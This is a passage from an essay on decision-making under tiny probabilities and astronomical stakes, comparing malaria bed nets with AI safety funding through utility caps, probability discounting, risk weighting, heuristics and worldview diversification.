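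Capping utilities creates a problem near the ceiling, where even huge gains hardly count. Kosonen imagines a choice between two options that depend on a coin toss. With the first, heads creates a large number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. With the second, heads creates far more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches. If the value of the smaller number of lives is already close to the ceiling, the extra lives may not make up for the chance of a second headache.

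A ceiling on the value of the whole world, rather than on the lives a donor saves, has the stranger effect of making nets worth far less if humanity survives. Suppose the same formula applies to everyone who lives from now on. If humanity survives and 10¹⁶ people live, the total is so near the ceiling that the 200 lives saved by nets are worth about two-millionths of one life. They count almost in full only if a catastrophe ends humanity after 8 billion lives. With *p* at 10 percent, the nets are therefore worth about 20 lives, nearly all of it from the cases where the catastrophe happens, while the AI programme is worth about 99,000. That makes the programme about 5,000 times as good as nets. This ratio is far below the 5 million that plain expected value gives, but ten times the ratio when the ceiling applied only to the lives the donor saves.

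Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, raise this kind of objection with a story about Utopia. Its historians are almost certain that past generations lived as well as the present one, but they can't rule out that someone falsified the records. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the ceiling and the first policy adds almost nothing, so the second may rank higher. It's hard to see why the value of helping living people should depend on how well strangers lived long ago.

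### Ignoring small probabilities

Under probability discounting, the donor picks a threshold, treats every outcome less likely than that as impossible, and maximises expected utility over the rest. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in the eighteenth century to deal with the St Petersburg game. Among recent defenders, Bradley Monton holds that we ought to discount this way, and Nicholas Smith holds that we are permitted to.

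Agents who ignore tiny probabilities need a threshold, and Kosonen collects some proposals. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet arrived at one in 144,768 by comparing the daily chances of death at 47 and at 37. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the right figure varies from person to person.

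When *p* is 10 percent, the AI programme has a one in ten million chance of averting a catastrophe. Buffon and Condorcet would treat that chance as zero, while Monton would count it in full. But the 10 percent risk itself is far above all three thresholds, so a donor also has to decide whether to apply a threshold to the risk of catastrophe or to the programme's chance of averting it.

How the donor divides up the outcomes also matters. A 10 percent risk over a century, spread evenly over its 36,525 days, is a risk of about one in 365,000 each day. If each day counts as a separate outcome, both Buffon and Condorcet would have us ignore the whole risk. A sensible remedy is to group outcomes that are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version of this, "tail discounting", in which the donor ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and disregards only the extremes at either end,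 except to break ties. Extinction at 10 percent is too likely to fall wholly inside the tail, so when the programme lowers that 10 percent by one ten-millionth, the reduction counts almost in full.

Tail discounting, which ignores tiny probabilities, barely affects choices with moderate probabilities, whereas a cap on utility distorts even a coin toss. But tail discounting needs a threshold, and it treats a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives as no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

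Yoaav Isaacs made a more general objection to Smith. He argued that anyone who neglects small probabilities must either accept enormous risks for trivial rewards or violate dominance, the principle of preferring an option that is at least as good in every case and better in some. For example, someone who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 will take a one-in-a-million risk of death for a penny. If they are offered this a million times and judge each offer separately, they will earn at most $10,000 and have a 63 percent chance of dying.

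Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson raised a related problem about risks to other people. A factory that exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death would kill ten of them on average, though each person's risk is below the threshold. We can avoid this problem by adding up the risks before applying the threshold, but Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that people with ordinary limits on their information could add them up.

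### Paying for what you could keep

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines its subject as cases where people pay even though they knew in advance which choices they would face.

For example, a donor who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 might hold a ticket that will save ten lives if a coin lands heads. If it does, a trader will offer to swap those ten lives for a 1.5-in-100,000 chance of saving a million. The donor knows they will accept, because that chance is above their threshold and worth 15 expected lives. Before the toss, however, their chance of saving the million is only 0.75 in 100,000, which they ignore, so the later swap seems to make their ticket worthless. They therefore pay the trader a fee to withdraw the offer, though they could have kept the ticket without paying by refusing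 the swap.

The donor's preference between the two prizes has reversed because both now depend on a coin toss. This violates independence, another standard axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option not change their order. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, considers several ways to avoid the independence money pump and concludes that the pump undermines the plausibility of discounting. A donor could resolve in advance to refuse the swap, but after heads they would have to turn down an option they prefer.

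The only relevant work found from 2025 or 2026 concerns a closely related rule. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, like the gamblers with the two urns, are also open to a money pump. Their argument doesn't assume that an agent who has chosen irrationally once expects to choose rationally afterwards. It counts against favouring bed nets over AI safety work purely because the odds for nets are better known, although a donor who does so may still have good reason to think the expected benefit of nets is higher.

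### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak lets people care about how an option's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. In her theory, a gamble that gives utility *b* with probability *q*, and a lower utility *a* otherwise, is worth

**a + R(q) × (b − a)**

where *R* is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If R(*q*) equals *q*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *R* is *q* raised to a power above 1, the better outcome gets less weight than its probability.

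*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who can visit one reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new bird pleases her as much as the last, so expected utility favours the gamble by 50 to 49. Under risk-weighted expected utility theory with R(p) = p^1.5, R(½) is about 0.35, so the gamble is worth only 35 birds. Many people think it would be rational for her to take the 49, and this is the best argument for the risk-weighted theory.

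Risk weighting does not stop the mugger. If utility has no ceiling, he can always name a payoff large enough to make up for a small R(*q*), as Beckstead and Thomas observe. Risk weighting also need not weaken the case for AI safety. Suppose the only possibilities are survival and extinction, and the programme raises the chance of survival from 90 percent to 90.00001 percent. With the exponent at 1.5 and *V* at 8 billion, the programme is worth about 1,140 lives, compared with 800 without risk weighting, because someone averse to risk cares more about avoiding the worst outcome.

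But extinction may not be the worst outcome. Richard Pettigrew criticizes longtermism, the view that our most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future. He assumes that humanity could last a billion years in misery, and measures utility in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight with exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
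| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The donor can give to a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or to a Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes grow or shrink in proportion. In expectation, giving to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years. But risk weighting divides the weight of the long happy future by about 300 and multiplies the weight of the miserable one by 1.5. Preventing extinction then adds roughly three times as much weighted misery as weighted happiness. Pettigrew finds that for any risk-weighting exponent above 1.5, the best choice is to give to the Quiet End Foundation.

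Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who aren't averse to risk themselves. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers has to decide alone whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice may seriously harm others we should give more weight to the cautious among them. If so, even a donor who doesn't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of future people. A risk-neutral utilitarian can reject this step, since on their view only the total matters, regardless of the climbers' attitudes to risk.

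The result also depends on guesses as rough as any in the Institute's calculation. If the miserable future has a probability of one in a hundred million instead of one in ten million, the Happy Future Fund ranks highest at an exponent of 1.5. Someone who sides with Sheila about birds might well take the recommendation to end humanity as a reason to doubt the formula. Pettigrew expects many readers to blame the longtermist's ethics instead, and takes no position himself.

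### Wanting to make the difference yourself

People who prefer bed nets often say they don't want to risk achieving nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor called Evie who has $1,000 to give. She could spend it on reducing extinction risk, with perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction, or on global health, with a much higher chance of doing a more modest amount of good. She chooses global health even though she thinks reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value.

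Evie is averse to risk in the difference she makes, which is not the same as being averse to risk in how the world turns out. In the running example, the first attitude favours nets, which save 200 lives for certain, and the second favours the programme. An exponent of 1.5 raised the programme's value to 1,140 lives when applied to how the world turns out. When the donor applies the same exponent to their own impact, a one-in-ten-million chance of saving 8 billion people, the value falls to a quarter of a life. If *V* is 10¹⁶ instead, the value is about 316,000 lives and the programme is ahead again.

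Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to argue that a benevolent person shouldn't be like Evie. The numbers measure how good the world will be.

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 plus a little |

Option A offers an even chance of 10 or 20 units of value, and option B offers an even chance of 10 or slightly more than 20. Anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should choose B. But A always improves on doing nothing by 10, whereas B improves on it by either nothing or slightly more than 20. A donor who dislikes risk in how much difference they make will therefore choose A if B's extra value is small enough.

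Groups of such donors can do worse still. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain, with a small harmful side effect, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both gamble, they save four lives in total with no side effects. But each dislikes the risk of achieving nothing, so both choose the certain option. Together they also save four lives, but they cause the harm twice. Many small donors to a long-shot project may be in a similar position. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that Evie acts wrongly, since things other than benevolence may also matter, such as wanting a meaningful life.

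### The leverage penalty

Hanson made his proposal in response to Yudkowsky's original post about the mugging. If one person decides the fate of *N* others, at most about one person in *N* can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, we should therefore give a probability of no more than 1/*N* to the hypothesis that we are that person. Suppose our evidence is *K* times as likely if the hypothesis is true as it is if it's false. As long as *K* is much smaller than *N*, the expected number of lives at stake is at most about

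**N × (1/N) × K = K**

*N* cancels, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Hanson's rule has an advantage here over a probability threshold or a utility ceiling because its numbers come with a reason.

It also removes *V* from the calculation for the AI programme. A donor who hears that $1 million will decide whether 10¹⁶ people live should start from a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. To raise that to the running example's probability of one in ten million, they need evidence that favours the claim by a billion to one, which is about as strong as calling 30 coin tosses correctly in advance. To match bed nets, they need evidence that favours it by only 200 to one.

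Yudkowsky explained the difficulty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. However vivid the display, there is some chance, say one in a trillion, that the victim is hallucinating it, so it can favour the mugger's story by at most a trillion to one. That is far too little to overcome a penalty of one in 3↑↑↑↑3. The victim must still regard the story as practically impossible, despite having seen better evidence for it than most of us have for anything. By the formula, they should also hand over the money, even though they are sure the mugger is lying, because a *K* of a trillion makes the threat worth a trillion expected lives.

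The penalty also applies only to influence over other people. Bostrom's mugger offers extra happy days to Pascal himself, so counting people, as Hanson does, gives Pascal no reason to refuse.

### The devil's 50,000 deals

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no cleverer rule avoids these drawbacks. In their story, which is much like the Lifespan Dilemma that Kruel cited, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. You accept, and he keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life but has only about two chances in 10²² of working, so you almost certainly die that night.

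Each trade looks like an improvement, but the final ticket looks much worse than the year you started with. You can respond in three ways. You can be timid and refuse some trade, even though it offers an arbitrarily large gain for a tiny drop in probability. You can be reckless and take them all. Or you can deny that "better than" is transitive, and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Denying transitivity invites a money pump of its own, since the devil could sell you the tickets one by one and then charge you to have the first one back.

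The rules in this section stop at very different places.

| Rule | Trades accepted | Final ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | all 50,000 | 2 chances in 10²² |
| Risk weighting, exponent 1.5 | all 50,000 | 2 chances in 10²² |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 35,214 | about 1 chance in 2 quadrillion |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | 9,205 | about 1 chance in 10,000 |
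| Ceiling worth a trillion years | 15 | 98.5 percent chance of 10¹⁵ years |

A threshold does little to protect the dying person. Even with Buffon's threshold, they trade a certain year of life for a ticket that almost certainly fails. The ceiling protects them much better, but after the fifteenth trade they would refuse any number of extra years if accepting lowered their chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point.

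To show why such timidity is hard to accept, Beckstead and Thomas consider a machine with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to exchange it for a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of lives, however large. But the machine can be improved in steps. After the first step, it still has a 10 percent chance of working, and when it works it saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 lives in the other case. Almost everyone would call that an improvement. After the second step, it saves 100,000 lives in the 99 cases and 998 in the other. After a thousand steps, it has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person has to say that at least one of these steps made things worse, or give up transitivity.

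### Can we live with fanaticism?

Recklessness, as Beckstead and Thomas use the term, is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that however good a sure outcome is, and however small a probability, a large enough good at that probability is better. Hayden Wilkinson accepts this view. *In defence of fanaticism* begins with a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of creating perhaps trillions of blissful lives. Wilkinson prefers the long shot and argues that the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism may find that their choice depends on what happened in an ancient civilisation they cannot affect. They may even know that they would prefer the long shot whatever historians discovered about that civilisation, yet still refuse it today.

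Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied that fanatics have the same kind of problem. Kosonen's thesis gives an example that compares the St Petersburg game with a sweetened version in which every prize is slightly larger. The sweetened game is plainly better, but whatever finite prize it pays, a fanatic would rather swap that prize for a new play of the ordinary game, which has infinite expected value. So the fanatic, too, knows that they will change their mind whatever happens.

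Fanatics can also lose money this way. Suppose a trader will offer the swap for $100 once the prize is known, but will leave now for $50. The fanatic foresees that they would accept the swap and end up with the worse game and $100 less, so they pay the $50, even though they could have kept the sweetened game for free by refusing both offers. The money pump against probability discounting is therefore a poor reason to become a fanatic.

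Beckstead and Thomas add that a fanatic must put any chance of an infinite reward ahead of every finite one. For any guaranteed number of years, a fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some much longer life, so they must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever. Neither AI safety nor malaria would then come first, unless working on it were the best route to the infinite reward.

Christian Tarsney has explored a way to avoid both extremes, which requires only that we reject an option if another stochastically dominates it. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Neither saving one life for certain nor an even chance of saving four dominates the other. But we are also uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains, and Tarsney showed that this background uncertainty can make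 the option with the higher expected value dominate.

Suppose the background follows a curve that falls away exponentially on both sides, with a scale of *s* lives. A chance *q* of saving *X* lives then dominates saving one life for certain, provided that

**q × (1 − e^(−X/s)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/s)**

The right-hand side is about 1/*s* when *s* is large. If *s* is a million, a one-in-100,000 chance dominates as long as the payoff is at least about 105,000 lives, which is close to what expected value requires. A one-in-ten-million chance never dominates, however large the payoff, because the bracket on the left can't exceed 1. The width of the donor's uncertainty therefore sets the threshold, so it isn't an arbitrary choice. For the AI programme to dominate 200 certain lives, with *V* at 8 billion, the scale of the background has to be at least about 2 billion lives. That isn't much for someone who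 counts every life, past or future, anywhere in the universe. Below that scale, Tarsney's principle permits either choice, and the donor needs another way to decide.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, rejects the demand for a universal rule. It argues that decision theory is a tool that breaks when the values are huge, and that it isn't irrational to stop using it then, since people managed without it for most of history. This is an appealing response to the devil's deals, but a donor needs to know at what point the tool breaks. The devil's first trade is surely a good one, and there is no obvious place to stop between it and the last.

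### Risks of 10 percent, 1 percent and 10⁻¹⁰

Most of this debate concerns probabilities far smaller than the ones the Institute gave for an AI catastrophe. The table shows how many lives the $1 million programme is expected to save under each rule when *V* is 10¹⁶ and *r* is one in a million. Bed nets save 200 lives. The ceiling applies to the lives the donor saves, and the risk weights leave out Pettigrew's miserable future.

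| Rule | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | 1 billion | 100 million | 1 |
| Ceiling of a trillion lives | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Ignore *p* if below 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 100 million | 0 |
| Ignore *p* if below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 billion | 100 million | 1 |
| Ignore *p* × *r* if below 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore *p* × *r* if below 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 billion | 100 million | 0 |
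| Risk weights on the world, exponent 1.5 | 1.4 billion | 150 million | 1.5 |
| Risk weights on the donor's own impact | 316,000 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ |

The leverage penalty isn't in the table because it applies to the claim that this particular donor's money will decide the outcome, and its effect depends on the evidence for that claim.

At 10⁻¹⁰, the programme loses to nets even without a cap or threshold, and only a still larger *V* would make it win. At 10 percent or 1 percent, the risk itself is above every proposed threshold, and a cap on utility lowers the programme's value but still leaves it ahead of nets. The programme then loses only if the donor applies a threshold like Buffon's to the chance that their own contribution averts the catastrophe. Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.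 Discounting the donor's chance would also rule out voting for the sake of the result, which is a practical reason to be wary of it. A voter in a swing state has a similar chance, about one in ten million, of deciding a presidential election.

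## Should a reasoner with limited knowledge use heuristics instead?

A donor still has to estimate *p*, *r* and *V* before applying a utility ceiling or a probability threshold. Most people deciding where to give $500 have neither the evidence nor the time to do this well. They could instead use a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the available information. For example, they could give to whichever charity a trusted evaluator recommends.

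### Choosing something good enough

The economist Herbert Simon thought people had too little time, information and computing power to choose as textbook rational agents do, by listing every option, working out what each might lead to and picking the best. Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with such limits should reason and choose. In the 1950s Simon described a strategy called "satisficing", in which the agent decides what would be good enough and takes the first option that qualifies. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound. She looks at the apples one at a time and buys the first that fits, even though there may be a better one, because finding it isn't worth an hour's search.

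A satisficing donor might look for a charity that saves a life for $5,000 or less. If she finds bed nets first, she stops without considering AI. The $1 million AI programme would cost $1,250 per expected life, counting only people alive now, if *p* is 10 percent and *r* is one in a million. She may therefore have missed something four times as good, though she could know this only by trusting those two guesses.

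The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes two ways to think about reasoners with limited minds. Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer change the standard of rationality to suit them, while Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky keep the old standard and study how people fall short of it. Karlan (2020) takes a middle position. He argues that an ideally rational adviser would tell us to reason with heuristics, because trying to follow the ideal rules would make us less accurate, and that we don't need a radically new theory of rationality to explain this.

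His position relies on a distinction between what makes an act best and how we should choose one. A fielder can catch a ball without solving the equations that determine where it will land. He runs so that the ball seems to move towards him in a straight line. Similarly, a donor can believe that the best gift is the one with the highest expected value and still decline to choose by multiplying *p*, *r* and *V*. When Yudkowsky called the formulas of decision theory laws, he was describing the standard for the best act. Kruel mostly worried about people using them as a procedure for choosing, so both could have been right.

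### Why a simple rule can beat a full calculation

A simple rule saves effort, and sometimes it also gives better answers. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, cite studies of people predicting tennis matches, including those at Wimbledon in 2005. People who recognise only one of the two players do quite well by betting on that player and ignoring everything else about the match. This works because successful players get more attention, so a familiar name is a sign of past success.

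Statisticians explain such results by dividing a model's expected error into three parts:

**expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance**

The irreducible error comes from noise that nobody can predict. Bias is the tendency to be wrong in the same direction, and variance measures how much the model's answers would change if we fitted it to different data. A complicated model usually has less bias, because it can capture more of the real pattern, but more variance, because it also captures accidents in the data. Thorstad and Mogensen give the example of predicting how many miles a car will last, where adding the driver's weight to the make and model will probably make the predictions worse.

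Investors face the same trade-off. The "1/N rule" divides money equally among the available assets, and a 2009 study by Victor DeMiguel and colleagues is often cited for comparing it favourably with more complex strategies. To see how that could happen, suppose the true average returns of some funds have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, but each fund's return varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20, and, for simplicity, that the investor knows the average across all the funds.

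| Method | Irreducible error | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all funds alike | 400 | 4 | 0 | 404 |
| Estimate each fund from 10 years of returns | 400 | 0 | 40 | 440 |
| Estimate each fund from 100 years of returns | 400 | 0 | 4 | 404 |

Treating the funds alike ignores real differences between them, but the investor needs a century of records before estimating those differences does any better.

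Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment beats both methods if the investor knows how much the funds differ. It pulls each ten-year estimate ten-elevenths of the way back to the average, which lowers the avoidable error from 4 to 3.6. But if the investor thinks the funds differ by 4 points when they differ by 2, the avoidable error rises to 5.3, which is worse than ignoring the records. A donor who has a poor idea of how much charities differ could make the same mistake.

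### Heuristics for clueless agents

Thorstad and Mogensen apply these ideas to people who care about the far future. If the long-run effects of an act account for most of its expected value, then even deciding whether to get out of bed early requires a forecast of the next billion years. Since we are clueless about most of those effects, we may have no idea what to do, and trying to find out would take far too long. Someone who insists on precise probabilities might have to compare a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that getting up early prevents a catastrophe with a 10⁻¹⁴ chance that sleeping in does, and nobody can tell such small probabilities apart.

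Thorstad and Mogensen respond by asking how people should decide rather than what they should do. A person can choose the right act in an irrational way. For example, an investor might buy the best available stock because voices in his head told him to. They think we often know which way of deciding is sensible even when we don't know which act is best, and they illustrate this with three choices.

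Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects of their options, including work on existential risks. Someone with $500 to give should let a larger organisation decide if possible, and otherwise do a quick version of the same analysis. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should think briefly about the day ahead and ignore the far future.

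The difference is partly a matter of effort. If a month of research would make a gift 20 percent more effective, it is worth $100 to the donor with $500 and $200 million to the one with a billion. This argument applies to AI too, since an unprecedented risk is no quicker to study than any other. But it only justifies the small donor in relying on someone else, who must then do the research. And if 2,000 people with $500 each follow the same rule, it directs $1 million, so whoever recommends the rule should give it as much thought as a $1 million gift deserves.

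The argument from bias and variance is harder to apply to Friendly AI research. Long-range models need many variables and assumptions, and the high variance this creates is a good reason to distrust them. But to show that a simpler rule does better, we have to compare its predictions with what happens. Thorstad and Mogensen acknowledge that the usual tests of bias and variance need observations of the thing predicted, and nobody has observed the long-run effects of getting up early. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe either. A rule that ignores the possibility has no variance, but it may have an enormous bias that we can't measure.

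We can ignore the far-off effects of an early start and still use most of what we know about the choice. We can't treat the effects of AI safety work the same way, because its whole purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. So Thorstad and Mogensen don't tell the billionaire to ignore existential risk.

### Baez and the bet you make once

The mathematician John Baez said it would take him a while to find a long-shot charity he trusted. *People neglect small probability events* quotes his three reasons why he wouldn't give $100,000 to somewhere like the Singularity Institute. The first was that someone who dislikes risk and has little time tends to put off examining options that will probably fail, however much they might achieve. He thought this was sensible and didn't feel bad about it.

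His second reason was that you shouldn't always maximise expected utility if you only live once. Averages are a good guide to small bets you make repeatedly, but caution may be wise when the stakes are high and you can't repeat the bet. Finally, he would put the money in his retirement account if he could, because feeling more secure might free him to do riskier and possibly very good things.

Commenters objected that the second reason confuses money or lives with utility. An agent who dislikes risk can assign less utility to each extra gain. Such an agent might refuse a bet offered once but accept it if offered a thousand times, while maximising expected utility in both cases. One commenter suggested that Baez was using "utility" to mean something like years of healthy life, in which case he and the economists needn't disagree.

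A donor also has less to lose than an investor. Karnofsky later pointed out that a failed investment can bankrupt someone, but failing to do any good has no comparable penalty. Baez's retirement account is a good reason not to give away money he may need, but it doesn't help him choose between charities once he has decided to give.

Another reply is that society makes many such bets even if Baez makes only one. Suppose 500 donors back 500 different projects, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a breakthrough. About five will succeed, and the chance that they all fail is less than 1 percent. Most donors will get nothing for their money, but if they were all as cautious as Baez, society would lose those breakthroughs.

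This is a strong argument for backing speculative medical research. It is weaker for AI safety because the projects are all useful only if the same danger is real. If *p* is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that AI would not cause a catastrophe anyway, in which case none of the 500 projects prevents one. Funding many teams protects donors against one team's ideas being useless, but it doesn't protect them against being wrong about *p*. They would have to fund other causes too to protect against that.

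### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky set out his own way of handling such choices in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. The case for Friendly AI research, which multiplies *p*, *r* and *V*, is an example. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and limits the weight given to any uncertain perspective.

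Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each, then reduces the estimates for various doubts. In his example, the thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice. The thinker cuts the space estimate by 95 percent for being speculative, then by 75 percent for doubts about the organisation, 80 percent because experts prefer vaccines, and 95 percent because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. This leaves a quarter of the initial vaccine estimate and one part in 8,000 of the initial space estimate, so space research still comes out ahead if its initial estimate was more than 2,000 times as high.

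The AI programme would pass this test easily with *V* at 10¹⁶, since it then looks 5 million times as good as bed nets. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, it looks just four times as good and fails badly. Like any fixed discount, these deductions can't outweigh a large enough *V*.

A cluster thinker treats the same doubts as separate arguments. The space calculation favours the second charity, but the cluster thinker gives it little weight because it is so uncertain. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as good. The better organisation, the experts' opinion and the record of similar charities can then outweigh the calculation.

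Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect better decisions this way. A long chain of reasoning can fail because of one bad estimate. Hanson gave ten conditions for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) a probability of 50 to 80 percent each, but if one of them really has a probability of one in 100,000, the probability of all ten is about one in a million at best. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters combine several models and become suspicious when one gives a wildly different result from the rest. He also imagines a drunk person who has found a clever argument for jumping from a height. Any discount they apply to the argument comes from the same impaired mind, so they would be safer with a firm limit on how much such an argument can influence them.

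The economist Robert Wiblin replied in the comments with an example. Suppose a charity that promotes space colonisation already scores five out of five for possible impact but loses on other grounds. If scientists then discovered that the universe is 10²² times as large as anyone thought, the charity's score couldn't rise, so the decision would stay the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky denied that cluster thinking sacrifices the average result for a better typical one, and thought an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged.

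Beckstead's objections were more practical. Several minor reasons for an act shouldn't outvote one uncertain reason to think it would cause a nuclear meltdown. He also found a problem in Karnofsky's attempt to formalise the method, which weights each model's estimate by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. Suppose one model puts an act's value at 1,000, give or take 10, and another puts it at 10,000, give or take 100. The combined estimate is

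**(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) ≈ 1,089**

The second model is just as precise in proportion to its estimate, yet it hardly affects the answer. Beckstead thought it should dominate.

Helen Toner, another commenter, asked how to distinguish a cluster thinker from someone who produces a new excuse whenever an old one fails. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook one for the other.

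Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking. It exposes assumptions to criticism and produces ideas that conventional wisdom would suppress. He would use it to explore ideas, and cluster thinking to choose between them. He thought it made sense to support a promising idea that was probably flawed, as long as the organisation behind it was good at testing and improving its ideas and there was no better use for the money. So a donor who rejected the Institute's calculation could still have funded the Institute if they thought it learned well from criticism, though in 2012 Karnofsky had doubted that it did.

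### Dividing money between worldviews

A large funder can support more than one cause. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky proposed putting substantial money behind each worldview that seemed highly plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours a particular kind of giving. One person might think that the far future matters most, and another that we should help the poorest people alive today.

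His argument depends on diminishing returns. He guessed that, for causes such as AI risk, a funder already giving tens of millions of dollars a year would do only about twice as much good by giving ten times as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one share of the money does 5 units of good in the best and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting one share into each does 14 units of good, whereas putting all ten into the best does 10.

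The same assumption leads a funder to split money between two worldviews. Suppose the funder has $11 million, and AI safety does five times as much good per dollar as global health. One unit in the table is the good that $1 million does in global health.

| Split | Good from AI safety | Good from global health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI safety | 10.29 | 0 | 10.29 |
| Half to each | 8.35 | 1.67 | 10.02 |
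| $10 million to AI safety, $1 million to global health | 10.00 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| All to global health | 0 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The third row is the best possible split, but that split depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky saw little sign of diminishing returns in giving cash to the world's poor. If the global health money went to cash transfers that achieved one unit per $1 million at any scale, AI safety should get only about $1.8 million.

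The split also assumes that neither cause is overwhelmingly better. If AI safety did 1,000 times as much good for the same money, and both causes had diminishing returns, global health should get about $560 of the $11 million. Karnofsky said his argument doesn't apply when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. He thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable, but he reached that view through something like cluster thinking. A donor who takes a *V* of 10¹⁶ at face value would not agree that they are comparable, so diversification alone can't persuade them to fund malaria nets.

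Karnofsky also argued from fairness that people with different values, not knowing which of them would become rich, might agree that whoever did would give something to everyone's favourite cause. With such steep diminishing returns, the rich person would give up at most half of what they could achieve for their own cause, while the others would gain far more. A funder with staff in several fields can also move quickly if it changes its mind about which field matters most.

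### Open Philanthropy's turn to AI

By then Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI. GiveWell had been looking beyond evidence-backed charities through a project called GiveWell Labs. According to a later note in GiveWell's *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts*, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, became one of the leading funders of AI safety work.

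In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky announced a plan for the project that had begun at GiveWell to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. He was interested in "transformative" AI, which brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He justified the plan by calling the cause extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He also thought AI was one of the most dynamic and unpredictable areas of science, and that learning about it quickly would help the project give well later.

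The three criteria involve mostly the same factors as the formula. Importance depends on *p* and *V*, while neglectedness and tractability affect *r*. But a funder can judge a cause to be strong on all three without needing an exact number for any of them or an astronomical *V*. GiveWell's offshoot said in its focus-area statement that confident forecasts about AI were difficult or impossible, but didn't consider this a reason to stay out of the field.

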